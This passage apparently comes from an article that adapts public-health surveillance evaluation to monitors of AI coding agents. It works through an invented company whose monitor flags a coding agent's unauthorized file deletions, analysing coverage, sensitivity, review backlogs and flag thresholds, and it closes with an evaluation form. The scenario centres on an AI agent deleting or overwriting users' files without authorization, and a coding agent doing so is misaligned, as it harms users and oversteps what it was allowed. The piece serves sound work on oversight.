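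Reviewing a flagged conversation and acting on it need different thresholds. Reading a conversation about violence takes a few minutes and intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy, so a company can justify doing it even when the probability of a real threat is low. Calling the police requires stronger evidence because it can do far more damage if the person is innocent.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer is available. If there is a backlog, opening one flag delays another, and reviewers should start with the flags with the largest expected benefit per minute of review. Buehler and colleagues note that the perceived threat and the resources for investigation change over time, so the right balance between sensitivity and predictive value may change too.

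### The evaluation, task by task

Calder is an invented company that sells a coding agent. Its numbers are also invented, except its monitor's 83% sensitivity, which comes from Anthropic's test of auto mode. The monitor flags deletions and overwrites that the user may not have authorized. Calder keeps a copy of every deleted or overwritten file for 24 hours. A reviewer who opens the flag within that time can restore the file, but after that the loss is permanent.

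For Task A, the evaluator talks to customers, reviewers and the engineers who maintain the monitor. Customers turn out to care about mistaken restorations as well as lost files, so the evaluation has to measure both.

Task B is to describe the system. A case is one command that deletes or overwrites a file without the user's authorization and would cause a permanent loss if nobody reversed it. The process is simple. Software flags a command, and one person reviews the flag and restores the file if necessary. The monitor costs $40,000 a month to run. Five reviewers cost another $60,000 a month and can review 4,000 flags in that time, which gives the $15 cost per review.

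For Task C, Calder sets its standard before anyone collects evidence. The monitor should prevent at least half of all permanent losses from unauthorized commands. If it falls short, Calder will not sell the agent to new customers until the monitor meets the standard.

Task D, gathering the evidence, takes one month:

| Link | Evidence | Estimate (95% interval) | Harmful events left |
|---|---|---|---|
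| All harmful events | Estimated from the flags, as explained below | 1,000 (750–1,340) | 1,000 |
| Covered | The monitor read 2 million of 2.5 million commands that changed files | 80% | 800 |
| Flagged | It flagged 332 of 400 planted cases | 83% (79–86%) | 664 |
| Reviewed in time | Reviewers opened 4,000 of 6,667 flags within 24 hours | 60% | 398 |
| Judged correctly | They recognized 180 of the 200 planted cases they opened | 90% (85–93%) | 359 |

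The total comes from working backward. A second reviewer checked a random 400 flags and confirmed 40, for a PVP of 10%. That implies about 667 true cases among the 6,667 flags. Dividing by the monitor's sensitivity and coverage gives about 1,000 harmful events:

667 / (0.83 × 0.80) ≈ 1,000

The interval from 750 to 1,340 accounts only for chance in the sample of 400 flags. Coverage and timing have no intervals because Calder counted every command and every flag. The monitor reads 80% of all commands, but it could read a different share of the harmful ones.

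The chain from event to prevented harm is then:

1,000 × 0.80 × 0.83 × 0.60 × 0.90 ≈ 359

Calder's monitor catches 83% of unauthorized deletions, but the company prevents only 36% of the losses. More of the unprevented losses occur at the review stage than at any other, because reviewers open about 266 true flags too late.

Calder's own records show 539 restorations, including 180 that were mistakes. Of the 4,000 flags that reviewers opened, about 3,602 were harmless, and reviewers wrongly reversed 5% of those. A manager who counted all 539 restorations as harm prevented would overstate the monitor's usefulness by half.

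At $500 per event, the 359 prevented losses are worth about $179,000 a month. Subtracting the $100,000 operating cost and $10,800 for mistaken restorations leaves a net benefit of about $69,000. But suppose a survey suggests that a quarter of these customers would have noticed the problem and restored their files in time without help. The monitor then prevents only 269 losses, and the net benefit falls to about $24,000.

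### Which link to improve

Calder has not met its own standard, so the conclusions in Task E must include a remedy. The table shows how many losses Calder would prevent by raising one link by ten percentage points.

| Change | If the other links stay the same | With the same five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 359 | 359 |
| Coverage from 80% to 90% | 403 | 359 |
| Sensitivity from 83% to 93% | 402 | 397 |
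| Reviewed in time from 60% to 70% | 418 | Not possible with this many flags |
| Judged correctly from 90% to 100% | 398 | 398 |

In the middle column, raising the lowest percentage helps most, because ten percentage points is a larger proportional increase from 60% than from 80% or 90%. The last column is more realistic because the number of reviewers limits how many flags Calder can open.

If reviewers can open only 4,000 flags, monitoring more traffic that resembles the rest does not increase the number of true flags they open. It adds true and false flags in the same proportion, so 10% of the flags they open are still real. It would shift some protection to the newly covered customers, but only by delaying help for others. Greater sensitivity still helps because, in this example, it adds true flags without adding false ones.

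A sixth reviewer seems worth the $12,000 a month. Six reviewers could open 72% of flags in time and prevent about 430 losses. That is 72 more losses than five reviewers can prevent, and preventing them would be worth about $36,000. Before hiring anyone, Calder should check whether the monitor raises too many flags.

### How extra flags can reduce the harm prevented

A lower flag threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The table assumes that 800 harmful events a month reach the monitor and that the five reviewers open flags without knowing which are most likely to be real.

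| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flags a month | Reviewed in time | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06% | 1,680 | 100% | 432 |
| 75% | 0.17% | 3,999 | 100% | 540 |
| 83% (current) | 0.30% | 6,667 | 60% | 359 |
| 90% | 0.80% | 16,714 | 24% | 155 |

Calder could prevent 540 losses instead of 359 by reducing its monitor's sensitivity to 75%, because reviewers could then open every flag. Lowering the threshold until sensitivity reaches 90% would prevent only 155, because most of the true flags would expire in the queue. The number could be even lower if reviewers rushed or stopped taking the flags seriously.

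The damage comes from the order in which reviewers open the flags. If they always opened the highest-scoring flags first, the additional flags would stay at the bottom of the queue. Reviewers would then open roughly the same 4,000 flags at any of the three lower thresholds and prevent about 540 losses at each.

This also weakens the case for a sixth reviewer. Raising sensitivity from 75% to 83% adds 64 true flags and about 2,600 false ones, so only 2.4% of the additional flags are real, which is below the 4% threshold for opening a flag. Once Calder opens the best flags first, a sixth reviewer would prevent only about 17 more losses a month, and preventing them is worth less than the reviewer's $12,000 cost. The additional flags had looked much more valuable because they were judged by the average PVP of 10%.

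Calder's evaluator therefore recommends raising the flag threshold and ranking the queue. This should increase the net benefit from about $69,000 to $160,000 a month without new staff. It would also prevent 54% of losses, just above the company's standard.

But the margin is small. If the monitor reads 70% of harmful commands instead of 80%, the result is 47% and Calder still fails. The evaluator also advises leaving spare capacity, because 3,999 flags would take up all of the reviewers' time and a busy week could create another backlog.

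For Task F, Calder names an engineer to make the change and sets a date for repeating the measurements. It also shares the results with customers and surveys those whose traffic the monitor does not read. Calder does not take on new customers until the new measurements confirm that the monitor prevents at least half of the losses.

### A one-page report

An evaluation report can be short. *Evaluation of the avian influenza surveillance system in Enugu State Nigeria, 2015-2017* (Chieloka, Ameh and Stephen, 2021) describes how reports of sick poultry reach the authorities, then gives a brief finding for each CDC attribute. It counts a report as timely if it arrives before the second week of the following month, and only 47% to 51% of reports met this standard each year.

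Farmers who were still waiting for compensation after the authorities killed their birds might not report another outbreak, so Chieloka and colleagues recommend paying them promptly.

Some of the numbers are less helpful. The PVP of 79.5% comes from samples across Nigeria, while in Enugu, three of the five suspected cases were confirmed, or 60%. The sensitivity of 66.7% is based on a handful of cases, but the evaluation gives no confidence interval. It also leaves out costs because Chieloka and colleagues did not have permission to publish them.

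The form below is still organized by attribute and adds columns for uncertainty and for who should check each entry. The last column shows how much an outsider can fill in from Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards, product announcements and transparency pages.

| Attribute | Measure | Data needed | Main uncertainty | Who should check | Can an outsider fill it in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Share of harmful events stopped | Every link in the chain, and what would have happened anyway | Errors in all the links combine | Outside evaluator | No. OpenAI counts police referrals but not their results |
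| Cost | Fixed cost, cost per flag and cost to users | Accounts, reviewers' time, user survey | Users' losses are hard to price | Auditor and customers | No |
| Simplicity | Number of steps and organizations | Flow chart | Practice may differ from the chart | Reviewers | Partly. Both companies describe their processes |
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases flagged | Planted cases and a sample of unflagged events | Test cases may be easier than real ones | Outside tester with secret cases | Partly. Both publish results on test sets |
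| Predictive value positive | Share of flags that are true cases | Random sample of flags | Reviewers may be wrong | Second reviewer who can't see the first decision | No |
| Predictive value negative | Risk that remains without a flag | Sensitivity and base rate | Some kinds of harm have no test | Outside evaluator | No |
| Timeliness | Time from event to action, and number of flags still waiting | Time of each step | Undiscovered cases have no end date | Auditor with access to logs | Only for single incidents |
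| Coverage and representativeness | Share of activity read, and how the rest differs | Traffic counts and a survey of unmonitored users | Unmonitored use may be riskier | Outside evaluator | Partly. OpenAI lists which requests its monitor reads |
| Acceptability | Share of users who turn the monitor off | Settings and user survey | Defaults can hide dislike | Customers | Partly. Anthropic reports how many sessions bypass permission checks |
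| Data quality | Share of records that are complete and correct | Sample of records and a better source | The better source may also have gaps | Second reviewer | No |
| Stability | Time offline, and time when traffic went unread | Daily test messages | Silent failures | Engineers from another team | Only for failures that the company discloses |
| Flexibility | Time until the monitor detects a new kind of harm | Dates and repeated tests | The next new harm may be harder | Outside tester | No |
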